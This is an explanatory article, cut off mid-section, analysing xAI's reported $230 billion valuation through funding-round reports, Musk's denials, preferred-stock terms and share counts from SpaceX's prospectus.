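# xAI's $230 billion valuation and its fundraising in 2025 and 2026

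## What xAI is and how a private company gets a valuation

xAI is an American artificial intelligence company that Elon Musk started in March 2023. It makes Grok, a chatbot and the family of language models behind it, and it runs Colossus, a group of data centres in and around Memphis, Tennessee, where it trains those models. Since March 2025 it has owned X, the social network formerly known as Twitter, and since February 2026 it has itself belonged to SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company. It has changed its name twice since then. It became SpaceXAI in July 2026, as Moon (2026) reported in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*, and Musk announced the switch to SpaceXSI that October, according to Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026). It did its fundraising of 2025 and January 2026 under the name xAI.

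xAI raised so much money because training models takes a great deal of hardware. Fortune (2025) reported that by May 2025 Colossus had 200,000 graphics processing units, the chips that do most of the computing in AI, and that Musk wanted a million more at a second site nearby. On 6 January 2026 xAI announced that it had completed a $20 billion Series E, its fifth lettered funding round. xAI did not publish a valuation, but press reports put it near $230 billion.

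### From a share price to a valuation

Unlike shares on a stock exchange, which have a price all day, shares in a private company get a price only when somebody buys some. That happens mostly in funding rounds, when the company creates new shares and sells them to investors. *Why Private VC-Backed Cos. Need A New Valuation Method*, by Strebulaev and Vasconcelos, defines the post-money valuation as the price per share in the latest round times the number of fully diluted shares. "Fully diluted" means all the shares that would exist if every option, warrant (a right to buy shares at a set price) and convertible security became common stock (ordinary shares). The pre-money valuation is the post-money valuation minus the new money raised in the round.

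Suppose a company has 80 million shares and has promised its employees options on another 10 million. Investors then buy 10 million new shares at $10 each, so the company receives $100 million. The fully diluted count, which includes the options, is now 100 million shares. The post-money valuation is $1 billion, the pre-money valuation is $900 million, and the new investors own 10%. A founder with 45 million shares has gone from owning 50% of the company to 45% without selling any, which is called dilution.

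Only $100 million of that billion is cash. The other $900 million comes from applying the price of a tenth of the company to the nine tenths that nobody bought or sold. The founder may not be able to get $10 for each of 45 million shares, since the round tested demand for only 10 million.

Reporters often quote a valuation without saying whether it includes the money being raised. If a company sells $20 billion of new shares at "a $230 billion valuation", it may have been worth $210 billion before the sale and $230 billion after, or $230 billion before and $250 billion after.

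xAI and X were both privately held, so neither had to disclose its finances to the public (Ortutay, 2025, *Elon Musk sells X to his own xAI for $33 billion*). Outsiders had to rely on what Musk, the company or people close to a deal chose to tell them. That changed in part when SpaceX prepared to sell shares on the stock market in 2026 and had to file a prospectus with the US securities regulator. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), part of that prospectus, lists the price and number of shares for each series xAI issued.

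### Why new investors may pay more than a common share is worth

Investors in a funding round usually buy preferred stock, while founders and staff hold common stock. If the company is sold or shuts down, it must pay preferred shareholders before common shareholders. Investors can also usually convert their preferred stock into common stock. xAI's preferred stock worked this way. SpaceX wrote that in a sale, preferred shareholders were entitled to either the original price of each share or its value as common stock, whichever was greater, and would be paid before common shareholders.

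That protection is worth money. Go back to the invented company and suppose that investors see two equally likely futures, one in which a buyer pays $1.5 billion for it and one in which it fails and goes for $50 million. (Leave aside interest and the cost of exercising options.)

| Outcome | One preferred share | One common share | Whole company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale for $1.5 billion | $15 | $15 | $1.5 billion |
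| Sale for $50 million | $5 | $0 | $50 million |
| Average | $10 | $7.50 | $775 million |

In the good case, the preferred holders convert and everyone gets the same amount per share. In the bad case, the company owes the preferred holders $100 million but has only $50 million, and they take all of it. A preferred share is therefore worth $10 on average, so $10 is a fair price. A common share is worth only $7.50, which makes all the shares together worth $775 million. The headline figure of $1 billion is 29% higher because it applies the price of a protected share to 90 million unprotected ones.

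This matters less when failure is unlikely. If the $50 million sale had a one-in-ten chance of happening, and the company otherwise sold for about $1.06 billion, the preferred share would still be worth $10, but the common share would rise to $9.50 and the headline valuation would be only about 5% too high.

In *Squaring venture capital valuations with reality*, Gornall and Strebulaev (2020) used the financial terms in legal filings to value each class of share at 135 American companies with reported valuations above $1 billion. Reported post-money valuations averaged 48% above their estimates of fair value, and for 14 companies the reported figure was more than double the estimate.

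One of Gornall and Strebulaev's cases is the payments company Square, which sold 9.7 million Series E shares at $15.46 each in October 2014. Multiplying that price by Square's 388 million fully diluted shares gave the $6 billion valuation the financial press reported. They put the fair value at $2.2 billion. Square had promised its Series E investors at least $18.56 per share if it went public. When it did so a year later at $9, those investors received extra shares to make up the difference, at the other shareholders' expense.

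A company's post-money valuation can rise while its fair value falls if it offers new investors generous enough terms. In August 2008, after several failed launches and during a financial crisis, SpaceX sold preferred shares at a price that raised its post-money valuation by 36% from the previous round. It got that price by promising the buyers twice their investment back. Gornall and Strebulaev estimate that the company's fair value fell by 67% over the same period.

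I would be wary of carrying the 48% over to xAI, however tempting it looks.

The average reflects companies that gave recent investors strong extra rights, such as a guaranteed return when the company goes public (15% of the sample) or repayment ahead of all other investors (30%). SpaceX's summary of xAI's terms includes no guaranteed return, but under those terms automatic conversion depends on a public offering that meets set criteria. The National Law Review lists protection from automatic conversion among the rights that can make one series worth more than the rest. The error for xAI is therefore probably in the same direction, but its size is unknown.

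### Shares, loans and rented equipment

The money a company says it has "raised" can include both equity and debt. Equity is money from selling new shares. The company doesn't have to repay it, and investors' returns depend on what the shares become worth. Debt is money the company must repay with interest. Lenders get no shares, so a loan doesn't add to the fully diluted share count or enter the post-money calculation.

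A special-purpose vehicle is a separate company set up to own particular assets, such as a few billion dollars' worth of chips. It raises its own money from shareholders and lenders, buys the chips and rents them to the AI company. The vehicle pays the chip supplier directly, so the money never passes through the AI company's bank account, and the AI company's share count doesn't change.

Suppose the invented company announces that it has raised $300 million: $100 million from its share sale, $100 million in loans and $100 million through a vehicle that buys chips. Its post-money valuation is still $1 billion and its pre-money valuation $900 million. Subtracting the full $300 million would wrongly give a pre-money valuation of $700 million.

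Existing shareholders can also sell their own shares, and the money goes to them. xAI was pursuing several of these transactions at once in June 2025. The Irish Times (2025) reported that staff would sell $300 million of shares to new investors, and that a larger issue of new shares was expected to follow. Fortune reported that the group was also seeking $5 billion of debt. Only the staff sale, which would bring xAI no cash, came with a valuation: $113 billion, a figure from a merger two months earlier.

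### The merger with X in March 2025

On 28 March 2025 Musk announced that xAI had acquired X. *Musk says his xAI startup bought X at $33 billion valuation* (Turner, 2025) quotes his post, in which he wrote that the deal valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion. The figure for X was $45 billion minus $12 billion of debt, because a company's owners are entitled only to what is left after its lenders are repaid. A new parent company, XAI Holdings, held both businesses, which had a combined value of $113 billion.

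No cash changed hands. According to SpaceX, each share in X's holding company became 2.776 shares in the new parent, and each share in the old xAI became one. In a swap like this, each group's stake depends only on the ratio between the two companies' values. On Musk's figures, X's owners were due about 29% of the combined company, and they would have been due the same 29% if he had halved both values. The merger is therefore some evidence of what X was worth relative to xAI, but very weak evidence that the two companies together were worth $113 billion.

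Musk held a majority of the votes in both companies, so even the ratio was not negotiated between independent parties. In *Musk's social media firm X bought by his AI company*, Bensinger cites an xAI investor who said Musk had not asked investors for approval. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, thought the $45 billion was no coincidence, because it was $1 billion more than the price of Twitter in 2022. Prince Alwaleed bin Talal of Saudi Arabia, a large outside investor, was content with the deal and said he had asked for it. But he held stakes in both companies, so he had less reason than most to mind how the value was split between them.

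A company that buys an unrelated business normally records what it bought at the price it paid. Because Musk controlled both companies, SpaceX instead carried their assets over at their historical values and recorded no new goodwill, which is normally the amount paid above the value of the identifiable assets. The audited accounts therefore can't be used to check the $80 billion or the $33 billion.

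Both figures have some outside support. X had raised close to $1 billion that same month at roughly its 2022 valuation, Turner reported, and Musk had earlier sounded out investors about a round that would value xAI at about $75 billion. Bensinger, citing a media report, described that round as already complete, at $10 billion. The staff sale in June offered new investors shares at the $113 billion valuation, though the $300 million on offer was less than 0.3% of that total.

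X already owned part of xAI, holding 250 million of the 1,000 million Series A shares that xAI had issued. Musk did not say whether his $33 billion figure included those shares. If it did, the $113 billion includes their value twice.

Every valuation of xAI since that day has included the social network X, which affects how fast the company's value appears to have grown. The $230 billion valuation is nearly three times the $80 billion that Musk put on xAI alone, but about twice the $113 billion for the combined company, which is the one that raised the Series E. Part of that increase is new money from investors. At its merger price, X would make up about a seventh of the $230 billion. It is hard to establish whether investors in January 2026 still valued X at that price, since they bought shares in the whole group and SpaceX's prospectus contains no separate financial statements for xAI and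 X.

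## What unnamed sources, Musk and xAI said, July 2025 to January 2026

Reports of a $200 billion valuation for xAI began in July 2025, a month after its staff had been due to sell shares at a $113 billion valuation. From then until xAI announced the Series E in January 2026, nearly all public information about the valuation came from unnamed sources. Musk denied several of the reports as they came out.

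### July 2025: talks at up to $200 billion

On Friday 11 July the Financial Times reported that xAI was preparing a deal that could value it at $170 billion to $200 billion. According to Reuters' *xAI preparing to raise funds from Saudi's PIF, others at $200b valuation*, the newspaper cited people close to the discussions and cautioned that the talks were preliminary. It expected PIF, Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, to play a large role. PIF already had an indirect interest in xAI because it owned part of Kingdom Holding, Prince Alwaleed's investment company, which had $800 million in xAI.

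Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Seeks Up to $200 Billion Valuation in New Funding* (2025), citing its own source that day, one person familiar with the matter, reported that xAI was seeking $10 billion at a valuation of "as much as" $200 billion. The money would be in addition to $10 billion that xAI had just raised, half of it debt. A longer version of the story, Gulf News' *Musk’s xAI seeks up to $200 billion valuation in new funding*, adds that xAI had waited to go back to investors until it released its Grok 4 model, which it did that week.

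Musk replied on X: "xAI is not seeking funding right now. We have plenty of capital." Bloomberg had earlier reported that xAI was burning through $1 billion a month. At that rate, the $10 billion it had just raised would last ten months.

Both outlets gave $200 billion as the most xAI might get. Neither reported that an investor had agreed to pay it.

### September and October 2025: $10 billion, then Nvidia

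On 19 September CNBC's David Faber reported a $10 billion fundraising by xAI at a $200 billion valuation. CNBC cited sources with direct knowledge of the matter, according to Wealth Professional's *Musk denies xAI's $10 billion fundraising claim*. The Financial Express' *Musk says xAI is not raising capital after CNBC report* (2025), a Reuters story, gives the valuation as post-money, so xAI would have been worth $190 billion without the new cash, and the new investors would have owned 5% of the company. Within hours Musk posted: "Fake news. xAI is not raising any capital right now."

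Bloomberg's *Musk’s XAI Raises $10 Billion at $200 Billion Valuation* (2025) cites a person familiar with the deal, who put the round at over $10 billion and listed Valor Capital, the Qatar Investment Authority and Prince Alwaleed among the investors. A second person told Bloomberg that xAI also wanted $3.5 billion of debt as part of the round to expand its data centres.

The outlets differed on whether the deal had closed. Bloomberg wrote that xAI "has raised" the money and credited Faber with reporting that a deal had closed. Reuters took CNBC to be describing a round still in progress. The difference matters because Musk's denial that xAI was raising money at the time could be true if the round had already closed.

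Reuters also compared the $200 billion with a July figure of $75 billion from PitchBook, a firm that tracks private companies. PitchBook's figure probably leaves out X, because it is less than the value Musk had put on xAI alone in March. The $200 billion was 2.7 times PitchBook's figure from two months earlier, but only 77% more than the $113 billion for the merged company, which the new investors were buying into.

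In October the reported amount rose again, to $20 billion. Bloomberg's *xAI to Raise $20 Billion After Nvidia and Others Boost Round* (2025), citing people with knowledge of the matter, reported that the total included some equity and debt in a special-purpose vehicle that would buy Nvidia's chips and rent them to xAI. Nvidia would reportedly invest up to $2 billion.

That same day, 8 October, CNBC asked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the report. "I'm super excited about the financing opportunity they're doing," he replied, according to Sun (2025), in *Jensen Huang Confirms Investment in xAI*. He added that Nvidia was already an investor and that he regretted not giving Musk more money. PYMNTS, in *Nvidia CEO Invests in xAI and Is Surprised by AMD/OpenAI Pact*, took this as confirmation that Nvidia was in the latest round.

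Huang was a named source with reason to know, and he spoke 19 days after Musk wrote that xAI was not raising any capital. His interview is the best evidence from that autumn that xAI was raising money, but he did not mention the price in either account. He also had his own interest in the answer, since he was being asked whether Nvidia was financing customers so that they could buy its chips.

### November 2025: the price goes to $230 billion

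On Thursday 13 November CNBC reported that the round was a $15 billion Series E. Accounts of its report differ on whether xAI had already raised the money. DealStreetAsia's *Elon Musk's xAI raises $15b Series E funding*, an early version of the Reuters story, says CNBC reported that xAI "has raised" it, counting September's $10 billion at a $200 billion valuation and another $5 billion. The American Bazaar, a news site, says CNBC reported that xAI "is raising" it.

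Musk responded with one word, "false". When Reuters asked xAI for comment, it received what Kachwala's *Elon Musk says report on xAI's $15 billion fundraise is 'false'* described as an apparently automated reply, "Legacy Media Lies". The headline of Teslarati's *Elon Musk debunks report claiming xAI raised $15 billion in funding round* presented the report as disproved, but the reporter noted that Musk had not explained whether the whole story was wrong or only parts of it.

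Five days later the Wall Street Journal reported that xAI was in advanced talks to sell $15 billion of new shares at a $230 billion valuation. Most reports in these months cited only people familiar with the matter, but the Journal reported that Jared Birchall, who manages Musk's personal wealth, had disclosed the terms to investors on the evening of Tuesday 18 November. According to Reuters' *Musk’s xAI in advanced talks to raise $15b*, the Journal could not determine whether the $230 billion valuation was pre-money or post-money. Reuters could not verify the report or immediately reach Birchall, and its email to xAI again returned the reply "Legacy Media Lies".

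A week later, on 25 November, sources told CNBC's Faber that xAI expected to close a $15 billion round at a $230 billion *pre-money* valuation. Investors had until the end of that day to get a share of the round, which was set to close on 19 December. Newsio's *Musk’s xAI to close $15 billion funding round in December*, a copy of CNBC's story, and TMTPost's *Musk's xAI Said to Secure $15 Billion Funding in December* give the same terms and dates.

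CNBC wrote that the new report confirmed its earlier one. CNBC's sources did repeat the $15 billion figure, but the valuation had changed. CNBC's 13 November report had mentioned only September's $200 billion valuation, while its 25 November report gave $230 billion before any new money.

A round's pre-money valuation excludes the new cash, so comparing it with the previous round's post-money valuation shows how much more investors would pay per share, assuming xAI issued no other shares in between. Going from $200 billion post-money to $230 billion pre-money means a 15% higher share price in about two months. If the $230 billion already included the $15 billion of new cash, the pre-money valuation was $215 billion and the increase was 7.5%.

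These reports are also hard to add together. CNBC's account of 13 November counted September's $10 billion towards the $15 billion, while the Journal described $15 billion of new equity at a higher price. An outsider in November could not tell whether the September money was separate, which would bring the autumn's equity investment to about $25 billion, or whether xAI had never closed the September round and was now offering a larger one at a new price.

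In December, with the round still open, Musk reportedly told xAI's staff that the company could draw on $20 billion to $30 billion of funding a year, and presented this as an advantage over competitors. *Elon Musk Has an Optimistic Message for xAI Staff* (Shibu, 2025) repeats Business Insider's account of the leaked meeting. Musk's most recent public comment on the fundraising was still "false".

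### The announcement of 6 January 2026

On 6 January, in a post headed "xAI Raises $20B Series E", xAI (2026) wrote that it had completed an "upsized" round, "exceeding the $15 billion targeted round size". CNBC had reported in November that the round was the Series E.

xAI named eight investors "amongst other key partners". Valor Equity Partners came first. Its head is Antonio Gracias, a friend of Musk's and a former member of Tesla's board. Two of the others are Gulf state investors, the Qatar Investment Authority and MGX of Abu Dhabi, and three are American investment managers, StepStone Group, Fidelity Management & Research and Baron Capital Group. xAI listed Nvidia and Cisco Investments, the investment arm of the network equipment maker, separately as "strategic investors", a term for companies that invest partly to help their own business. It credited both with supporting its build-out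 of computing hardware, which is what they sell.

Bloomberg's September list had also included the Qatar Investment Authority and Valor Equity Partners, if that is the firm Bloomberg meant by "Valor Capital". Prince Alwaleed was on that list too, but in January xAI named neither him nor PIF, which the Financial Times had expected to play a large role. The prince and PIF may have been among the "other key partners".

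xAI wrote that the money would speed up its infrastructure build-out, the development and deployment of its products, and its research. It did not divide the $20 billion among them. Much of the rest of the post was about the company's progress in 2025, including a claim of about 600 million monthly active users across X and Grok.

The post did not include a valuation or share price. xAI also did not disclose how much each investor had put in, when the round had closed, or how the $20 billion was split between equity and debt.

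Musk had been more open about earlier deals. When xAI raised $6 billion in May 2024, he wrote on X that the company had been worth $18 billion before the investment, according to Associated Press' *Elon Musk’s xAI raises $6 billion from Sequoia, Andreessen, and Saudi royals* (2024). He also published the valuations for the merger with X. This time he congratulated the team and thanked investors "for your faith in our company", as PYMNTS's *xAI Raises $20 Billion to Accelerate AI Product Development and Infrastructure Buildout* reported. Companies normally want to publish a price they are proud of, so xAI's silence about the price is a little odd. But it is weak evidence of anything, since xAI may have had unrelated reasons.

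The "upsized" round deserves some caution too. If investors ask for $20 billion of shares when a company is offering $15 billion, the price is probably not too high for them. But xAI did not say whether the extra $5 billion had gone into shares, and Bloomberg had reported in October that xAI was raising $20 billion, counting the chip vehicle. If that was the same $20 billion, xAI raised what it had planned three months earlier, and exceeded its $15 billion target only because the target left out part of that total.

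### How reporters filled the gaps

Reporters covering the announcement had a $20 billion round with no price attached, and they dealt with this in different ways.

Srivastava (2026), in the Reuters article *Musk's xAI raises $20 billion in upsized Series E funding round*, reported the amount raised, the target and the investors but gave no valuation.

CNBC projected that the funding would value xAI at about $230 billion, according to Hwang, a reporter at the Korean technology site DigitalToday. According to SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk’s xAI raises $20B funding round backed by Nvidia and Cisco* (2026), CNBC reported in November 2025 that the next round would value xAI at $230 billion.

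In *Elon Musk’s xAI raises $20 billion* (2026), two people with knowledge of the matter told The New York Times that the investment "could push xAI's valuation above $230 billion". The newspaper added that xAI had been on track to reach that valuation when it was raising $15 billion.

Silberling (2026), in TechCrunch's *xAI says it raised $20B in Series E funding*, wrote that xAI had not disclosed whether the investments were equity or debt. Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Closed $20 Billion Funding With Nvidia Backing* (2026) reported the same and added that xAI had not given individual amounts. It also cited Bloomberg's earlier report that Nvidia had planned to invest as much as $2 billion, which links the January announcement to the financing Bloomberg had described in October.

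CNBC's sources called the $230 billion valuation "pre-money" on 25 November, but Hwang's and SiliconANGLE's accounts both omit the word. A reader who sees only "$230 billion" will probably take it as the post-money valuation. An earlier retelling also changed a detail. In September, Gulf News' *Musk’s XAI raises $10 billion at $200 billion valuation*, a version of the Bloomberg report, mistakenly named the Saudi crown prince instead of Prince Alwaleed.

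The New York Times's wording supports that reading. If raising $15 billion would bring xAI's valuation to $230 billion, the pre-money valuation was $215 billion. The table shows what each reading implies, assuming all the money bought new shares.

| Reading of the $230 billion | New money | Pre-money | Post-money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-money, original target | $15 billion | $215 billion | $230 billion |
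| Post-money at the target, then more shares sold at the same price | $20 billion | $215 billion | $235 billion |
| Pre-money, original target | $15 billion | $230 billion | $245 billion |
| Pre-money, then more shares sold at the same price | $20 billion | $230 billion | $250 billion |

The pre-money valuation is the share price times the number of shares that existed before the round, so selling more shares at that price raises only the post-money valuation. The share price is about 7% higher if $230 billion is the pre-money valuation than if it is the post-money valuation.

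Any debt in the $20 billion would lower these post-money figures. If $5 billion of it was loans, for example, the post-money valuation would be $230 billion or $245 billion. xAI did not publish the split between debt and equity, so outsiders could not have calculated the post-money valuation even if they had been sure of the share price.

### What the denials were worth

Musk had denied reports of xAI's fundraising before. In January 2024 Bloomberg reported that xAI had secured $500 million of commitments towards a $1 billion goal, and that investors were discussing a valuation of $15 billion to $20 billion. Musk called this "fake news from Bloomberg". The Decoder's *Elon Musk says his AI startup xAI is "not raising capital"* (2024) noted that he did not specify what was fake. Days later the Financial Times, citing three sources, reported that xAI was seeking $6 billion at a $20 billion valuation.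 Musk wrote that he had "had no conversations with anyone in this regard".

There were reasons to believe him. In *Let's talk about why Elon Musk needs $6 billion for xAI*, Garfinkle (2024) thought Musk had limited options among American venture capital firms because many of them, including Sequoia and Andreessen Horowitz, had reportedly bought shares in OpenAI. Four months later, xAI announced that it had raised $6 billion from investors including both firms. The post-money valuation was $24 billion, somewhat above the Financial Times's figure.

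The Financial Times got the amount exactly right, which would be quite a coincidence if nobody had been discussing it. Musk may still have been telling the truth in January 2024, if the talks began soon afterwards.

A denial is evidence against a report only if the person issuing it is less likely to deny true reports than false ones. Suppose a reader thinks a report is 80% likely to be true, and expects Musk to deny every false report and 90% of true ones. After a denial, the reader should still think the report is 78% likely to be true. If the reader expected Musk to deny only 10% of true reports, that probability would fall to 29%. Musk's record with xAI seems closer to the first case.

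Musk's denials in July and September both contained the phrase "right now", so they could have been true even if talks were about to start or a deal had just closed. "False" in November is harder to interpret, because CNBC's report contained several statements and he could accurately call it false if any one of them was wrong. xAI's announcement later confirmed the Series E label and the $15 billion target, but two other details may have been wrong. If CNBC reported that xAI "has raised" the money, it was too early, because the Journal reported five days later that xAI was still in talks. If the Journal was right, the $200 billion valuation was also out of date by then. Musk could have been objecting to either point while xAI was in the middle of raising $15 billion.

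Musk may not have denied the $230 billion figure. Reuters and Quartz, covering the Journal's report, quoted only his "false" from the previous week, as did CNBC on 25 November. Musk denies so many reports that his silence would slightly support this one, but he may just have been busy. Quartz noted that he was at a White House dinner on the evening Birchall briefed investors.

xAI's "Legacy Media Lies" can be ignored altogether. Reuters received the same three words on 6 January, when it asked the company about its own press release.

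### What the unnamed sources could know

Many people would have known the terms of a $15 billion share sale, including xAI's executives, its advisers, the investors who were buying and those who had declined. Readers cannot tell which of them talked, and most would gain from a high published price. xAI was selling shares, and existing shareholders could value their holdings at the price new buyers paid. Even a buyer who had just committed money would rather hear that others were competing for the same shares.

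CNBC's report of 25 November could be read as a sales pitch. It came out on the day of the allocation deadline, and investors who were still hesitating would have learned from it that the round was about to close. The reported terms could still be accurate, and a false price would have been risky because the investors Birchall had briefed knew the real one. A source with something to sell is more likely to mislead by leaving things out. The $230 billion valuation, for example, doesn't show whether the shares on offer come with extra rights that make them worth more than everyone else's.

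The four outlets may not have had four separate sources. The Journal and CNBC published the same $230 billion figure a week apart, and both could have got it from people who had heard Birchall's presentation. In that case, their agreement would show that they reported the presentation correctly. The disagreement over whether the figure was pre-money or post-money could also have come from two people who heard the presentation and remembered it differently.

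The November reports are good evidence that xAI asked investors for a price of about $230 billion, but not that investors paid it. Birchall was presenting an offer, and CNBC's sources were describing a round that had not closed. After xAI announced the deal, the only new sources on the price were the New York Times's two people, who said that the valuation "could" exceed $230 billion. "Could" is odd here because the price per share is already fixed in a completed sale. They may have been unsure how much of the $20 billion had gone into shares.

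## What the share records show about the Series E

Investors in the Series E paid $75.46 a share. xAI left the price out of its January announcement, but SpaceX published it a few months later in its prospectus, along with the number of shares in each series. Those figures and the terms on which SpaceX bought xAI are enough to calculate how much of the $20 billion was equity and whether the $230 billion valuation already included that equity.

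### Where the $20 billion came from

The Series E was redeemable convertible preferred stock. At the end of December 2025, a week before the announcement, xAI had authority to issue up to 265.0 million Series E shares. At $75.46 each, selling them all would have raised $20.0 billion, the whole amount announced, without borrowing. The match is so close that xAI probably chose the limit with $20 billion in mind.

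By then it had sold 179.2 million of those shares for $13.5 billion. SpaceX gave the same numbers in an earlier version of the prospectus, and they come from year-end accounts that PricewaterhouseCoopers audited.

xAI raised more money in January. SpaceX's unaudited accounts for the first quarter of 2026 include 78 million new preferred shares, sold for $5.87 billion. SpaceX does not name the series, but it was almost certainly the Series E, because the buyers paid about $75 a share, SpaceX issued no preferred shares of its own that quarter, and xAI's preferred stock ceased to exist on 2 February, when SpaceX took over the company.

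The two amounts total about 257 million shares and $19.4 billion. So nearly all of the $20 billion was equity, which Bloomberg and others could not establish in January.

About half of the January money probably came from one investor. Humain, Saudi Arabia's national AI company, announced in February that it had invested $3 billion in the Series E for what it called a "significant" minority stake. Business Recorder's *Saudi’s Humain invested $3 billion in xAI’s Series E funding round* (2026) places the investment just before the SpaceX takeover. At $75.46 a share, $3 billion buys 39.8 million shares, a little over 1% of xAI.

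Tesla, the carmaker Musk runs, agreed in January to buy $2 billion of Series E shares. SpaceX acquired xAI before the regulatory waiting period ended, so in March Tesla received SpaceX shares instead. It owned 18,990,195 of them in May, after a five-for-one stock split. At the takeover's exchange rate, that corresponds to 26.5 million xAI shares at $75.46 each, the Series E price.

Tesla's money would bring the total to $21.4 billion. xAI probably did not count it in the $20 billion, because a letter agreement between the two companies is dated 16 January, ten days after the announcement. Another 26.5 million shares would also have exceeded the year-end limit.

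Without Tesla, the recorded sales fall about $0.6 billion short of $20 billion, and SpaceX does not explain the difference. xAI may have rounded up, or another investor may have paid only after the takeover, as Tesla did. SpaceX's cash-flow statement for the quarter includes about $450 million from share sales besides the preferred stock and Tesla's $2 billion. That could account for most of the difference or be unrelated to xAI.

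### Whether the $230 billion included the new money

SpaceX lists xAI's preferred shares by series but doesn't give xAI's fully diluted share count at the time of the round. The takeover provides another way to estimate that count.

SpaceX gave xAI's owners 443.4 million SpaceX shares (counted before the split), or 0.1433 for each xAI share. It paid $2.9 billion to holders who chose cash, at $75.46 per xAI share, and cancelled the xAI shares it already owned. Working backwards from these amounts gives the following estimate.

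| | xAI shares (millions) | Value at $75.46 (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanged for SpaceX shares | 3,094 | $233.5 |
| Bought for cash | 39 | $2.9 |
| Already owned by SpaceX | 55 | $4.1 |
| Total at the takeover | 3,188 | $240.6 |
| Minus Series E shares | 257 | $19.4 |
| Total before the Series E | 2,931 | $221.2 |

The share records don't fit a post-money valuation of $230 billion for a $15 billion round. That valuation would have made the shares that existed before the round worth $215 billion, but they were worth at least $221 billion. The fully diluted figure is higher, because the table leaves out options staff had not yet used and stock awards they had not yet earned.

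The $230 billion figure does fit as a pre-money valuation if options and awards added enough shares to those in the table. At $75.46 a share, xAI needed 3,048 million fully diluted shares before the round, 117 million (4%) more than the table shows. Options and awards could plausibly make up the difference, but this can't be checked directly because SpaceX reports xAI's staff awards together with its own.

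The takeover price also suggests that the $230 billion valuation excluded the money raised in the round. According to Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, Reuters reported that the deal valued xAI at $250 billion, which is $230 billion plus the $20 billion that xAI said it had raised. SpaceX offered some holders cash at exactly the Series E price, so it seems to have used the round's post-money valuation for the takeover. The $250 billion is good evidence of how the people doing the deal had counted the shares, though not of what xAI was worth, because Musk controlled both companies.

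The share counts imply that xAI's valuation was very probably $230 billion pre-money and about $250 billion post-money. The main alternative, that $230 billion was the post-money figure, would require xAI to have had fewer shares than it did. Newsio's copy of the 25 November CNBC report correctly called the figure pre-money. The New York Times was also right that the investment could take xAI above $230 billion, though the rest of its account favoured the post-money reading.

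### Five prices in less than three years

The Series E was the last of xAI's five rounds of preferred stock. SpaceX gives the price of the stock in each round. It also gives the total preferred stock sold each year, which shows roughly when each round took place.

| Series | Price per share | When sold | Amount | Reported valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1.00 | 2023 | $0.75 billion, plus 250 million shares held by X | None found |
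| B | $11.97 | 2024, announced in May | $7.0 billion | $24 billion post-money |
| C | $21.65 | 2024, announced in December | $6.0 billion | Almost double the previous one |
| D | $36.56 | 2025, after March | $4.4 billion, plus about $2.0 billion from SpaceX | Probably about $113 billion |
| E | $75.46 | By January 2026 | $19.4 billion | $230 billion, very probably pre-money |

The Series A matches a regulatory filing from December 2023 for a share offering of up to $1 billion. TechYes' *Xai elon musk securities offering* (2023) reported that xAI had raised $134.7 million by then and had a binding agreement to sell the rest. At the Series C price, the last before the merger, X's 250 million xAI shares were worth $5.4 billion. If Musk's $33 billion valuation of X included these shares, they made up about a sixth of it.

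xAI announced $6 billion for the Series B, as Associated Press reported, but the accounts contain $7.0 billion. More investors may have bought shares at the same price after the announcement. Musk had put the company at $18 billion before the investment, so the extra billion would make the post-money valuation about $25 billion instead of $24 billion.

Fortune (2024) cited a Financial Times report that xAI had raised $5 billion in its Series C, almost doubling its valuation. The share price rose by 81%, which is consistent with the reported increase in valuation, but the final amount raised was $6.0 billion.

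The Series D needs more caution because SpaceX, which Musk also controlled, bought 31% of it. xAI issued 175.0 million Series D shares at $36.56 each, but SpaceX counts only 120.1 million of them as outstanding, because a parent company's combined accounts leave out the shares it holds in its subsidiary. SpaceX owned the other 54.9 million, which cost about $2.0 billion.

The Decoder, citing Morgan Stanley, put xAI's June 2025 equity raise at $5 billion. The Series D totals $4.4 billion without SpaceX's purchase and $6.4 billion with it, so either the estimate was rough or xAI kept selling shares after June.

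SpaceX gives no valuation for the Series D. Dividing the merger's $113 billion valuation by the Series D price of $36.56 a share gives 3,091 million shares, close to the 3,048 million that a pre-money valuation of $230 billion implies. xAI therefore probably sold the Series D at around the merger valuation. No cash had changed hands at that valuation in March, but outside investors later paid $4.4 billion at a price that matches it, which makes the $113 billion a little more credible.

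The Series E price has even better support. Neither SpaceX nor X held any Series E shares at the end of December, by which time other investors had paid $13.5 billion for them. Some of those investors, including Valor Equity Partners, had close ties to Musk, and others sold hardware to xAI, but they were still spending large sums.

### How much each share gained

xAI's valuation grew 9.6 times between the Series B and the Series E, from $24 billion to $230 billion. Its share price rose 6.3 times over the same period, from $11.97 to $75.46. An investor who put $1 million into the Series B would have had shares worth $6.3 million at the Series E price, not $9.6 million.

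xAI's valuation grew proportionally more than its share price because the company issued new shares. A valuation of $24 billion at $11.97 a share implies about 2.0 billion shares, and $230 billion at $75.46 implies about 3.05 billion, which is 52% more. xAI issued some of the new shares to investors in the Series C and D and many more to the owners of X.

xAI issued some of the new shares for cash and the others for a social network, and both made the company larger. But buying a company with newly issued shares raises the buyer's total valuation even if investors think no better of the original business. The share price is therefore a better measure of how much investors' opinion of xAI improved.

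The merger had already added X's shares when xAI sold the Series D, so the Series D and Series E are simpler to compare. Within a year, the valuation rose to 2.04 times its Series D level, from $113 billion to $230 billion, because investors paid 2.06 times as much per share.

### What a Series E share entitled its owner to

The preferred stock is called "redeemable" because investors would receive a payment if somebody bought xAI or it shut down. They could not demand their money back at will. Because xAI could not fully control whether either event happened, the accounts list the preferred stock separately from ordinary shareholders' equity.

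In such a sale, Series E holders could take back their $75.46 a share before common shareholders got anything, or convert to common stock if that paid more.

Suppose a buyer had paid $100 billion for all of xAI's shares at the end of January 2026. The Series E holders would have taken their $19.4 billion back, and the Series D holders their $6.4 billion. That leaves about $74 billion for the other 2,756 million shares, or $27 each. Series B and C holders would have converted to common stock, because $27 is more than they had paid. So after a 60% fall from the post-money valuation, a Series E share would still have paid $75.46 and a common share $27. (This ignores staff options and Tesla's pending purchase.)

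All the original prices add up to about $40 billion. In a sale above that amount, the Series E holders would have got their full investment back, as long as the company had first repaid its lenders.

Some of the other terms were weaker than they look:

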